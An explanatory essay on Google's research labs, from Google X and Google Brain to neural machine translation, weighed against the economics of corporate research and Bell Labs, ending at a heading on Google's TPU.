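# Google X, Google Brain, DeepMind and the transformer as industrial research, compared with Bell Labs

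## What an industrial research laboratory is and how Google organised its own

An industrial research laboratory is a group that a company pays to do research, some of it without a product in view. General Electric opened one in 1900, and German chemical firms had them earlier. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, is the usual standard of comparison. Between 2011 and 2022 Google's research groups produced much of the basis of modern machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs improve from examples. Their best-known result is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which eight researchers published in 2017. Other companies, including OpenAI, then built large businesses on it.

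A productive laboratory therefore does not always bring its owner a matching profit. Output means everything the laboratory produces, including papers, methods, devices, software and trained people. Commercial capture is the share of an invention's economic value that goes to the company that paid for the research. Spillover is the share that goes to others through publication, copying or departing staff.

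Google had an early example of this in 2004, when two of its engineers, Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, published a description of MapReduce, a system that spreads a computing job over thousands of cheap machines and keeps working when some of them crash. According to MacKenzie's *The Future of Search* (2025), Google kept the code to itself, but the paper gave enough detail for Doug Cutting and Mike Cafarella to write Hadoop, a free equivalent. Cutting, then at Yahoo, called the paper "a pretty nice gift". Google went on using MapReduce to run its search engine, and a good part of the data-analysis industry developed around Hadoop.

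Companies long doubted that their own research would pay. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2019), in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, describe how railways and telegraph companies in the nineteenth century bought their inventions from outsiders and used their laboratories mostly to test materials and fix production problems. T. D. Lockwood, who ran the patent department at American Bell Telephone, wrote in 1885 that employing professional inventors "never will pay commercially". General Electric set up a research laboratory after German chemists developed rival lamps, and the laboratory soon produced the tungsten filament. Corporate research then flourished for some decades before declining, from about 30 per cent of American business spending on research and development in 1985 to less than 20 per cent in 2015. Google built its laboratories while other companies were closing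 theirs.

### Why companies underinvest in research

Respectable economic theory supports Lockwood's doubt. Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow set out versions of it in 1959 and 1962 respectively, both from work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* treated invention as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they see it, and once they have seen it they have no need to pay. Anyone who does buy it can reproduce it for almost nothing. Patents help somewhat, but using an idea in a product tends to reveal it, and employees who change jobs take it with them. Rationing information is also wasteful, because one factory's use of a better method does not reduce what is available to others. Economists call such goods public goods, and the San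 Francisco Fed's *Reasons for public support of research and development* (1998) gives the usual conclusion that free-riders benefit from knowledge without paying for it.

Research is also risky, and nobody can insure it, because a company insured against failure would have little reason to succeed. Arrow saw a partial remedy in large corporations, which in effect insure themselves by running many projects, each small relative to their revenue. He still expected private companies to spend too little on research, especially basic research, whose results are mainly used in other people's inventions.

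Suppose, for example, that a project costs $10 million and has a one in five chance of success. Success would be worth $100 million in total to everyone who uses the result, so the project's expected value to society is $20 million and it is worth doing. If the company can capture 30 per cent of that value, its expected return is only $6 million, and it will not fund the project. It breaks even if it captures 50 per cent. At 60 per cent it expects $12 million and goes ahead.

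Now suppose the invention would also end sales of a product that already earns the company $20 million. Success would bring in $60 million but lose that $20 million, so the expected gain drops to $8 million and the company abandons a project that a newcomer with the same capture rate would take on. Arrow proved a general form of this for inventions that cut costs. If a monopolist's profit is P before the invention and P′ afterwards, it gains only P′ − P by inventing, while an outsider who licenses a sufficiently large cost reduction to a competitive industry earns P′. The gap narrows for smaller inventions, but the monopolist's incentive is always weaker. Arrow allowed monopolies one possible advantage, that they might capture more of the value of what they discover.

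Nelson took a more favourable view of big companies in his 1959 paper. Because nobody knows in advance where a basic discovery will be useful, a firm with many product lines has a better chance of using it, and a monopolist can hold on to knowledge until it becomes useful. Google, with a near-monopoly in search and products from maps to email, fits both Nelson's favourable case and Arrow's unfavourable one.

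Almost half a century later, Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, stood by most of the argument but thought that both early papers had made uncertainty too tidy, because the people doing the research often had not even imagined the path it took, let alone put a probability on it. That is a fair objection to any calculation that gives research a one-in-five chance of success, and it matters for the transformer, whose later uses few of its first readers foresaw.

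### When the inventor profits

The capture rate in the example is an assumed number. Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper that became the standard account, examines what determines the rate in practice. Much depends on how easily others can copy the invention. Coca-Cola can sell its syrup worldwide and keep the formula secret. Nobody can do that with the simplex algorithm, a mathematical procedure for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, because anyone can use it once it is public. Teece thought that most technologies are closer to the algorithm than to the syrup.

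When an invention is easy to copy, the money tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets, which are the other things a company needs to profit from it, such as factories, customers, data or computing power. General-purpose assets are easier to get, since a maker of running shoes can rent an ordinary factory, but an inventor who needs a specialised sales force or a rare kind of plant has to bargain with its owner, who may take most of the profit.

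Teece's main case is the British firm EMI, whose engineer Godfrey Hounsfield invented the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional pictures of the body from x-rays. EMI launched it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals had never handled anything so complicated and needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide. General Electric and a firm called Technicare already sold medical equipment and had the staff for it. They took the scanner apart, copied its essential features and improved it where they could. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon passed Technicare. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize in 1979, the same year the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue. New federal rules on hospital spending had also shrunk the market in 1977, but EMI's two rivals faced the same rules.

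A published neural-network design is about as easy to copy as the simplex algorithm. By Teece's reasoning, the profit should go to companies with data centres, users and engineers, and Google had more of these than almost anyone. Google was like EMI, which invented the CT scanner, but also like General Electric, which had the resources to profit from it.

### The hybrid method

Corporate research is also hard to manage, because projects run for years and have few milestones that a non-specialist can judge. Arora and colleagues therefore argue that research survives only if a company shields it from the short-term demands of its business divisions. But research that is shielded too well loses touch with the business, which worries managers who remember Xerox PARC, the copier company's laboratory in California.

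Google chose not to shield its researchers from most product work. *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* (Spector, Norvig and Petrov, July 2012) explained the arrangement to other computer scientists. Norvig was Google's director of research at the time, so this is the company's own account. Google wanted results that helped users "within a few years at most". Typically one team explored an idea, wrote the software, maintained it and helped to run the resulting service. The team wrote production code (code fit to serve the public) or something close to it from the first day, and seldom built elaborate prototypes, because they delay launches. In a traditional laboratory scientists pass a finished result to engineers, who then have to turn it into a product. Google's researchers hoped to eliminate this handover.

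Google combined research with product work in several ways. Most often, a product team did research by solving a problem that nobody had solved at such a scale, as with MapReduce. The research group built Google Translate and Voice Search and then continued to run them as services. Engineers began the work on YouTube's recommendations, and researchers took it over with a different and perhaps deeper algorithm. Researchers also passed some of their work to product teams, such as the techniques for recognising audio and video clips that they gave YouTube. Welsh (2012), a computer scientist whom the paper thanks, wrote in a blog post, *Google's hybrid approach to research*, that most research at Google "happens during the day-to-day work of building products".

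Spector and colleagues tried to break long projects into shorter pieces with measurable results, each of which might be worth money by itself. Researchers could also use Google's computing power and test ideas on live services. Google's *Our Unique Approach to Research* (2012), the post that announced the paper, emphasised experiments on real systems with millions of users.

Google shared much of this work. Its staff published 13 papers in 2003, 130 in 2006 and 279 in 2011, and started more than a thousand open-source projects. Spector and colleagues thought the company gained feedback, collaborators, follow-up work by outsiders, and students who arrived already trained in its methods. In the economists' terms, Google was deliberately paying for spillover and expected to recover part of the cost through recruits. Spector and colleagues also argued that research helps protect any technology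 company by lowering the risk of "getting blindsided" by someone else's invention.

They acknowledged that people who work close to a product can get drawn into it and miss what is happening elsewhere. The method also resembles hill-climbing, in which one always takes the next step that leads upwards, so it might fail if progress required big leaps in very different directions. To address these weaknesses, they brought in visiting academics and interns and allowed exceptions, such as Google Chauffeur, the self-driving car project.

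Spector and colleagues give more description of the method than evidence that it works. They chose their own examples and declined to compare Google with other companies. They remarked that commercial impact is perhaps easier to measure than academic impact, but they gave paper counts for academic impact and no figures for commercial impact. The paper is good evidence of how Google's managers wanted research to work in 2012, but it cannot settle whether the arrangement was worthwhile.

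### Where the money came from

Google could afford to fund research without knowing whether it would pay off. According to MacKenzie, advertisements beside search results have brought in most of its revenue since its earliest years. In 2024 its parent company, Alphabet, took in $350 billion. Nearly $200 billion of that came from search advertising, about 12 per cent from cloud computing, and less than 1 per cent from the ventures that Alphabet calls its "other bets".

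*The dream of bringing back Bell Labs*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, attributes Google's ability to fund AI research to its "quasi-monopoly in search advertising". In August 2024 a federal court ruled that Google was a monopolist and had broken competition law, partly through the deals that made it the default search engine on phones and in browsers. The court put Google's share of general search in the United States at 89.2 per cent.

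Google is a very large example of Arrow's self-insuring corporation, which can bear the risk of research because almost any project is small beside its revenue. By Arrow's other argument, an invention that answered people's questions without a page of search results and advertisements would be worth less to Google than to a company with no search business to lose. MacKenzie thinks chatbots are probably a more serious threat to Google than the lawsuits.

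### The groups and their dates

Several groups with similar names did the work:

- **Google Research** (by the mid-2000s): the company's general computer-science group, the one that Spector and colleagues described.
- **Google X** (2010): a separate laboratory for long-shot projects, self-driving cars first among them.
- **DeepMind** (founded 2010, bought 2014): a London start-up that aimed at general artificial intelligence and kept its own name and management under Google.
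- **Google Brain** (2011): a neural-network group that began inside Google X.
- **Alphabet** (2015): the holding company that has owned Google and its sister ventures since then.
- **Google DeepMind** (2023): the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind, which Google reorganised again in 2026.

### Neural networks in brief

Most of what follows concerns neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers supply examples, nowadays often billions of them, and the parameters change until the program can do a task such as recognising a cat or translating a sentence. The developers do not write out rules for the task.

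The basic unit of a neural network takes in several numbers, multiplies each by its own parameter, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Many units side by side form a layer, and each layer passes its results to the next. The numbers going in might be the brightness of the dots in a photograph, and the number coming out a score for "cat". At the start the parameters are random, and so are the scores.

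Training a network means adjusting its parameters. Suppose a network has a single parameter, currently 3, and multiplies its input by it. For an input of 2 the right answer is 10, but the network gives 6. The error is 4, and training programs often square it, which gives 16. Calculus shows that the squared error initially falls at a rate of 16 per unit increase in the parameter. The training program takes a small fraction of that slope, say a twentieth, and raises the parameter by 0.8, to 3.8. The network now gives 7.6, and the squared error is 5.76. The program then moves on to another example. In large networks, it adjusts billions of parameters at once in the same way.

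Sentences are harder to process than photographs because they vary in length and the order of the words matters. For years the usual tool was the recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time. At each word, it uses the same parameters to combine the new word with a running summary of the earlier ones. That summary is a list of numbers of fixed length, so information from the beginning of a long sentence tends to fade. The network also can't process the fiftieth word until it has processed the forty-ninth.

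A graphics processor is a chip designed to draw video-game images, which requires doing the same simple calculation for thousands of dots at once. Researchers adopted these chips for training neural networks because each layer needs similar arithmetic, with many multiplications that do not depend on one another. A recurrent network can do the calculations within each step in parallel, but it must still run the steps one after another, which leaves some of the chip's capacity unused.

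## Google Brain begins at Google X, 2011 to 2013

Neural networks were out of fashion at the start of 2011. Over the previous five years the number of academics working on them had grown from a handful to a few dozen, according to *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016), a New York Times Magazine history of Google Brain. One of these academics was Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who also consulted for Google. Early that year Ng ran into Jeff Dean, the co-author of MapReduce, in a kitchen on Google's campus and described Project Marvin, a neural-network experiment he had recently helped set up with money from Google X.

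Dean had worked on a primitive neural network as an undergraduate in 1990. He was interested enough to give the project his "20 percent", the share of working hours that Google expected its employees to spend on something outside their main job. He suggested bringing in Greg Corrado, a colleague with a background in neuroscience, and in late spring Quoc Le, one of Ng's graduate students, joined as the first intern. By then some Google engineers were calling the project Google Brain. (Dean stayed until 2026, when he left to launch a start-up called Discovery Loop, as Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported.)

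Google X was a slightly odd home for Google Brain. Astro Teller, who runs X, said that Google created the laboratory for hard social problems with no direct link to its core businesses, according to Xconomy's *How the Google X Moonshot Idea Factory Works*. Better software for recognising speech and pictures is very close to those businesses. But Google's ordinary research groups wrote code for live services from the first day, and in 2011 no one knew which service would use a neural network. X had money for work at that stage, and its own history of the project, *Brain*, credits the laboratory with giving the team "space and time".

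### The cat experiment

People who believed in neural networks had long said the networks performed poorly because they were too small. Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto professor who had worked on them since the late 1960s, told Lewis-Kraus that his side kept saying "if I had a really big one, it would work", and admitted that this was not very persuasive. Google had enough computers to test the idea, and the Brain team built a network with a billion connections. Most networks at the time had between 1 and 10 million, according to *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.* (Dean and Ng, 2012), the post that announced the results.

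The team also wanted to train programs without labels. To teach a program to tell cars from motorcycles, developers normally collect tens of thousands of pictures and pay people to mark each one "car" or "motorcycle". Unlabelled pictures cost almost nothing. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tried to train a face detector on unlabelled pictures in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, which became known as the cat paper.

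The researchers took one colour frame, 200 by 200 pixels, from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Their network was an autoencoder, which turns a picture into a set of features and is trained to rebuild the picture from them. Its output is compared with the original picture, so nobody has to label the training data.

The network had nine layers, formed by repeating a three-layer stage three times. In the first layer of a stage, each unit took input from a small patch (18 by 18 pixels in the first stage) and computed a score, a weighted sum that is large when the patch contains the pattern the unit has learned. Each unit in the second layer pooled a 5 by 5 neighbourhood of these scores by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root. If an ear gives one unit a score of 4 and its neighbours 0, the pooled score is 4. It stays 4 if the ear moves slightly and a neighbour that has learned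 the same pattern scores 4 instead. The third layer evened out differences in contrast. Each stage took the previous stage's output as its input, so units near the top covered much more of the picture.

For each picture x, training reduced this quantity in every stage:

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

W₁ holds the weights that turn the picture into features, and W₂ holds those that turn the features back into a picture. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the pooled scores, where Hⱼ is the fixed set of weights for pooling unit j and ε is a tiny constant. Since λ was 0.1, each active pooling unit added a little to the total that training minimized, which favored describing each picture with only a few of them. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total.

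Le and colleagues then looked for a unit that had become a face detector. They showed the network 37,000 new pictures, 13,026 of them faces, and tried 20 thresholds for each unit, counting any picture that scored above the threshold as a face. The best unit classified 81.7 per cent of the pictures correctly. Answering "not a face" every time would score 64.8 per cent, the best unit in the same network before training scored 67 per cent, and the best of 100,000 simple filters cut from the training pictures scored 74 per cent. When they removed every training picture in which standard software found a face and trained the network again, the best unit fell to 72.5 per cent, so the detector did come from seeing faces. Another unit responded to cats and scored 74.8 per cent on a similar test.

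Dean and Ng wrote that the network had discovered by itself what a cat looks like. That fairly describes the training, but the researchers needed labelled pictures to find the cat unit among the others. Lewis-Kraus mentions another unit that responded to something between an ottoman and a goat.

Markoff's (2012) New York Times article, *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*, reported the result and made the group famous. X's web page retells the story inaccurately, saying that the team fed the network pictures of cats, which would have made the result trivial.

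Specialists cared more about the network's results on ImageNet, a database of photographs that people have sorted into categories. Le and colleagues added a classifier for each category to the top of the network and trained it all further on labelled pictures. On the version of ImageNet with 14 million pictures and about 22,000 categories, the network named the right category 15.8 per cent of the time, compared with 9.3 per cent for the previous best and less than 0.005 per cent for guessing.

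Dean and Ng credited this 70 per cent improvement to unlabelled data, but the paper's control experiment suggests that most of it came from training a big network in the ordinary way. When the same network started from random numbers and learned from the labelled pictures alone, it scored 13.6 per cent, which accounts for 4.3 of the 6.5 points gained. Unlabelled pictures mattered more on an older ImageNet version with about 10,000 categories, where the network scored 16.1 per cent without them and 19.2 with them, against a previous best of 16.7. They added two or three points in each test, a real gain but a good deal less than the announcement implied.

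### DistBelief

Training a network with a billion parameters on one of Google's machines was impractical, so the team wrote software called DistBelief to spread the work across many. Dean, Corrado and colleagues described it in 2012 in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*. They had considered MapReduce, Dean's earlier system, but found it badly suited to training, which repeats a short calculation many times.

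DistBelief first split a single network into pieces and gave each piece to a different machine. In the cat experiment, one copy of the network took up 169 machines, each holding the weights for one part of the picture. Machines exchanged messages only where a connection crossed from one piece to another. Splitting worked well for image networks, whose units each connect to a small patch, and poorly for networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. A speech network with 42 million parameters ran 2.2 times as fast on eight machines as on one, and adding more machines slowed it down. An image network with 1.7 billion parameters ran more than 12 times as fast on 81 machines, the largest speed-up among the networks tested, but only about 15 per cent of the ideal 81-fold speed-up.

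DistBelief then ran several copies of the whole network at once, each on its own share of the examples. A separate group of machines, the parameter servers, held the current values of all the parameters. Each copy fetched the latest values, processed a small batch of examples, sent back its updates and continued without waiting for the other copies. Dean and colleagues named the method Downpour SGD. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the usual name for training by small corrections.

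In the one-parameter example from the previous section, the parameter starts at 3, the correct value is 5, and the first correction is 0.8. If three copies all fetch the value 3 before any of them sends a correction, each sends 0.8, and the parameter rises to 5.4, past the correct value. A copy that fetched the parameter after the first correction would have received 3.8 and sent a correction of only 0.48. With hundreds of copies, most corrections are slightly out of date in this way.

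Dean and colleagues acknowledged that there was almost no theory to show that training would still work under these conditions, but they reported that in practice it worked remarkably well. It helped to train a single copy for a while before starting the others, and to use Adagrad, an existing technique that gives each parameter its own step size and shrinks it as that parameter's past corrections add up. The training was somewhat disorderly, but the system tolerated breakdowns. When all the copies move in step, one failed machine stops everything, whereas under Downpour it stops only one copy.

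Using 200 copies of the speech network and Adagrad, DistBelief reached a given accuracy in less than a tenth of the time that a single graphics processor needed. But it ran on a large cluster, and Dean and colleagues were aiming for speed "regardless of resource requirements". *Google DistBelief paper* (2017), a commentary on a computer-science blog, judged that later systems had long surpassed DistBelief, which could not spread training over many graphics processors, but that the parameter server was still in active use. Google's successor to DistBelief was TensorFlow, which it has offered free since 2015.

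### Whether the job needed 16,000 processor cores

Observers at the time attributed the result to scale. *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a Google employee's post on the blog Educating Silicon in the week the cat paper was presented, said the gain came "just by throwing more computation at the problem". If scale was Google's contribution, the advantage it gave lasted about a year.

In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), Coates, Huval and colleagues at Stanford repeated the cat experiment on three ordinary servers, each with four video-game graphics cards. (COTS means commercial off-the-shelf, and HPC high-performance computing.) Their main difficulty was communication. A graphics card could compute the corrections to the parameters from one picture in milliseconds, but sending a full set of parameters to another machine over an ordinary network would have taken at least eight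 seconds. They bought much faster network equipment and divided each picture among the cards, so that the cards mostly had to swap the strips along the edges of their sections.

They collected their own 10 million YouTube images and trained a network of 1.8 billion parameters, then one of 11.2 billion on 16 machines, which took about three days. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best unit in each network. Always answering "no" scores about 65 in every row. The two groups' test pictures differed somewhat, so small differences between the Google and Stanford columns mean little.

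| Unit detects | Google, 1 billion parameters | Stanford, 1.8 billion | Stanford, 11.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 81.7 | 88.2 | 86.5 |
| Human bodies | 76.7 | 80.2 | 74.5 |
| Cats | 74.8 | 73.0 | 69.4 |

The Register (2013), citing Wired, put the cost of Google's equipment at about $1 million and that of the Stanford kind at about $20,000. These figures are loose, but at a ratio of fifty to one, even large errors would leave Google's equipment much more expensive. The last column shows that size alone was not enough, since the largest network had the worst cat detector of the three. Coates and colleagues said they had not yet found a design that made good use of so many parameters.

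Stanford's result is not quite independent of Google's, because Ng was an author of both papers and Quoc Le helped the Stanford group reproduce the experiment. It does show how quickly an idea spreads when the people who had it also work at a university.

In 2012 Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, trained the network now known as AlexNet without Google's cluster, using two graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. It had 60 million parameters, learned from 1.2 million labelled pictures, and made nearly half as many errors as the best competing methods, according to Marovi's *ImageNet Classification with Deep CNNs*. Its scores cannot be compared directly with those in the cat paper, because AlexNet chose among 1,000 categories and the Google network among 22,000.

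The parameter counts are also misleading. AlexNet was a convolutional network, in which each small pattern detector slides over the whole picture using the same weights everywhere. Le and colleagues gave every location its own weights, hoping that the network would learn to ignore more kinds of variation. As a result, many of its billion parameters were used to learn similar things in different places.

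The believers were right that size had been the obstacle, but a university could reach the size they needed with some gaming hardware. Google's thousand machines were an early and expensive way of getting there. Unlike the universities, though, Google had a great deal of labelled data from its own services and could use the results in its products.

### Speech, pictures and Hinton's company

Brain's first big success in a product was speech recognition. Its speech team replaced part of Google's existing system with a neural network and got what Lewis-Kraus calls the best quality improvement anyone had seen in 20 years. Dean and colleagues trained a network for a commercial speech service on 1.1 billion snippets of audio, each with a rough label for the sound in it. The network had a twenty-fourth as many parameters as the cat network. Brain's first product success therefore came from labelled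 data, although the group had become famous for learning without labels. X lists photo search, YouTube recommendations and Google Translate among the later uses. Lewis-Kraus also writes that object recognition improved by "an order of magnitude", far more than the 70 per cent improvement in the published test.

Hinton spent time at Brain in its second year, about when Ng was leaving. He wanted to come for only three months, so for contractual reasons Google had to hire him as an intern, in a class of 25-year-olds. AlexNet won a few months later, and Google approached Hinton and his Toronto students with an offer. In March 2013 it bought their company, DNNresearch, according to *Timeline of Google Brain*, and all three joined Google. Hinton had assumed that Google wanted their intellectual property. "Turns out they were interested in us," he told Lewis-Kraus.

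That made sense, since Hinton's group had published how AlexNet worked and any competent engineer could build one. As Arrow's point about information implies, Google had no need to pay for a method it could read about. It could pay for the few people who knew what to try next, though it could not stop them from leaving again.

By this time Brain was leaving X. X says that the team returned to Google proper in late 2012, while the timeline puts the move in 2013 or 2014, with a question mark. Lewis-Kraus says that the team still had fewer than ten people. If X's date is right, the project spent less than two years there, well within the "few years at most" that Google's research managers allowed for ordinary projects. Brain needed X to pay for the work when no product group had a reason to, and did not need X's long horizon.

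### What Brain was worth, and the rest of X

Lewis-Kraus repeats a remark by Astro Teller, the head of X, that Brain had paid for all of X's costs. The remark goes back to an interview Teller gave the New York Times in early 2015, which Uberbin's *Astro Teller y el ROI de Google X* quotes. Asked whether any of X's products had paid off yet, Teller said it would be fair to say that Brain was producing value for Google "comparable to the total costs of Google X". In Lewis-Kraus's version, from the end of 2016, "comparable" had become "the entirety". 9to5Google's *Astro Teller* had already described the value as "a serious profit".

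Teller gave no figure, and he did not say how anyone had measured the value or whether "total costs" meant one year's spending or everything since 2010. The difference is large, because Business Insider, reporting the same interview, cited an estimate in the Boston Globe that Google had spent billions on X. Teller was also defending his own budget. His claim is still believable, since a modest improvement to speech recognition or search is worth a lot to a company with as many users as Google. X can fairly claim to have paid for Brain's start, but most of the value appeared after Brain had left X, in products that other parts of Google had built.

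Brain is also the best example from X, whose projects had mixed results. According to IEEE Spectrum, X first asks what is most likely to make an idea fail, and tests that before doing anything easier or more fun. Only a tiny fraction of ideas become official projects. At the end of 2014, these included self-driving cars, the Glass headset, the Makani flying wind turbines, nanoparticles for detecting cancer, and Loon, which was to deliver internet access from high-altitude balloons, according to Fortune (2014).

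Alphabet later shut Loon down. Analysts once thought Glass might bring in $11 billion in sales by 2018, but it never became a mass product. Wing, the drone-delivery project, operates in parts of Australia, Texas and North Carolina. The self-driving car project became Waymo, which now sells driverless rides and is X's strongest candidate for a large new business. Waymo has taken far longer than Brain and cost far more than a team of ten, and it is one of the "other bets" that brought in little of Alphabet's revenue in 2024.

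Waymo and Loon had to build what Teece would call their complementary assets: vehicles or balloons, permits, and customers who had never bought such a thing before. Brain's complementary assets were already on every Android phone. Brain was X's most valuable project, and its most important according to Google co-founder Sergey Brin in an interview summarised by CEO Interviews, but it was also the furthest from X's purpose of finding problems outside Google's core business.

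Outsiders cannot calculate X's success rate from this record, because X does not announce everything it tries. In Popular Science's *Google [X]'s Astro Teller Sees The Future* (2015), Teller mentioned a project that had run for more than two years with about 20 people, roughly twice as many as Brain had when it left X. He would not say what the project was.

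## Machine translation and the Tensor Processing Unit, 2014 to 2017

Quoc Le's network in the cat experiment condensed a picture into a few features and then rebuilt the picture from them. Le next wanted a network that could do the same with a sentence, and spent two years on the problem with a Brain colleague, Tomas Mikolov, according to Lewis-Kraus. Google already had a use for such a network in Google Translate, which dated from 2006 and had more than 500 million users a month by 2016. Translate cut each sentence into phrases, looked them up in a huge table of statistics, and applied rules to fix the word endings and order. Because it handled each phrase almost independently, its output sometimes looked like "a shaken bag of fridge magnets".

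### A sentence as a list of numbers

Le's solution, developed with two other Google researchers, was sequence-to-sequence learning. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) describes a pair of recurrent networks that translated English into French. The first, the encoder, reads the English sentence one word at a time and updates its running summary at each word. It passes the final summary to the second, the decoder, which predicts the French sentence one word at a time, taking each predicted word as its next input, until it predicts the end of the sentence. Both were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), recurrent networks with extra parameters that control what the summary keeps and forgets.

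Training on 12 million pairs of sentences adjusted the parameters to make the human translations more probable. Nobody had to mark which English word matched which French one. The summary of each sentence was 8,000 numbers long, regardless of its length.

Sutskever and colleagues fed in each English sentence backwards, so that its first word came right before the decoder had to produce the first French word. This raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches human reference translations. Five networks combined scored 34.8, compared with 33.3 for a standard phrase-based system and 37.0 for the best system on the same test.

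Sutskever and colleagues reported that, with the words reversed, their network had no trouble with long sentences. People who later worked on Translate disagreed. In his talk *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*, Schuster (2017), the engineer who led the conversion, blamed the fixed summary and said, "Translation breaks down for long sentences!" Lewis-Kraus puts the limit at about seven words, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 34.8 on ordinary news text. Perhaps the network did worse on Google's own material than on the public test.

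### Attention, from a university

In the same month, *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) proposed a way around the fixed summary. Cho and Bengio worked at the University of Montreal, and Bahdanau at a university in Bremen. Their encoder keeps a separate list of numbers for every word. One recurrent network reads the sentence forwards and another reads it backwards, and each word's list joins the two networks' summaries at that word.

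Before the decoder writes a French word, a small extra network scores how relevant each English word is to it. The decoder then receives a weighted average of the lists, mixed afresh for each French word:

eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

Here hⱼ is the list for English word j, sᵢ₋₁ is the decoder's running summary just before it writes French word i, and a is the small scoring network. The second line turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The third gives the mixture cᵢ.

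"The man" in French is "l'homme". The French article depends on the noun that follows, so a translator who looks only at "the" cannot choose among "le", "la" and "l'". If the scores for the first French word are 2 for "the" and 1 for "man", their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The decoder then gets mostly "the", with enough of "man" to pick "l'". For the second word the scores might be 0 and 3, which puts 95 per cent of the weight on "man". The scoring network learns with the rest of the model, from the translations alone.

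Bahdanau and colleagues trained networks with and without attention on the same sentences of up to 50 words. The network without attention scored 17.8 and got much worse as sentences lengthened. The network with attention scored 26.8, or 28.5 after longer training, and showed no decline at 50 words or more. Both scores were well below Google's 34.8, but Google combined five much larger networks with a bigger vocabulary. On sentences free of rare words, the longer-trained network scored 36.2 and the phrase-based system 35.6.

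Sutskever and colleagues credited Alex Graves with an earlier version of attention and called the Montreal version elegant. Attention spread quickly, and by late 2015 *Multi-task Sequence to Sequence Learning* cited several studies that had found it crucial. Google got a central part of its next translation system from a university's paper, so in this case it benefited from the spillover of another institution's research.

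### Rebuilding Google Translate

Turning the research into a product was slow at first. Schuster got two more engineers, Yonghui Wu and Zhifeng Chen, in autumn 2015, and they needed two months just to reproduce Le's results in Google's new software. Schuster told Lewis-Kraus that some of the original work "was not done in full consciousness."

At a company retreat in February 2016, Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado proposed to Macduff Hughes, the director of Google Translate, replacing ten years of code with a neural network. Hughes thought it might take three years, and Dean thought they could finish by the end of the year. A month later the new system beat the old one by seven BLEU points on English to French, where engineers considered a two-point gain outstanding. Hughes stopped all work on the old system. The team later asked for 2,000 more graphics processors and got them in ten days.

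*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes the resulting system, which has an encoder and a decoder of eight LSTM layers each, joined by attention. Plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers and very poorly beyond eight, so Wu and colleagues added each layer's input to its output before passing the sum on. Each layer then only has to learn what to change, which makes deep stacks easier to train. They also split rare words into pieces, such as "feud" into "fe" and "ud", so that about 32,000 pieces could spell any word.

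For each language pair, Google then asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The raters saw translations by the old system, the new system and a human side by side.

| Translation | Old system | Neural system | Human | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
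| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

The last column is the source of Google's claim that the new system cut translation errors by about 60 per cent. The figure is the share of the gap in scores between the old system and human translators that the new system closed, not a count of errors. That gap was small, since even the humans scored only about 5 out of 6. Measured against a perfect 6, the shortfall shrank by 25 to 49 per cent. That is still a large improvement for a product whose quality had nearly stopped rising, but the test used isolated, fairly simple sentences. Schuster complained about a headline that called the translations indistinguishable from human ones. The team thought the system was much better than before but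 not as good as people. Le and Schuster (2016), in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, admitted that it could still drop words and mangle names, and that it translated each sentence without regard to the rest of the paragraph.

BLEU is also an imperfect measure of translation quality. Wu and colleagues raised the English-to-French score from 40.4 to 41.2 with extra training aimed directly at BLEU. Human raters gave the translations 4.46 before that training and 4.44 after, so Google left it out of the product.

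In September 2016 Google moved all its Chinese-to-English translation, about 18 million translations a day, to the new system. Eight languages followed in November, covering over 35 per cent of Translate's queries, according to Android Authority's *Google Translate rolls out better text translations in eight languages* (2016). Lewis-Kraus counts nine months from the lunch to the November launch, and Schuster counts 13.5 months from the start of work on the new software. Both are far short of three years, and even the time from the 2014 paper to the launch was only a little over two years.

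Google spent heavily on Translate, which earns very little directly, because about half of the internet is in English and only a fifth of the world's people speak it. Better translation makes Google more useful to people who don't speak English. Schuster reported that English–Korean translations on Android phones rose 75 per cent in six months.

### A chip for running neural networks

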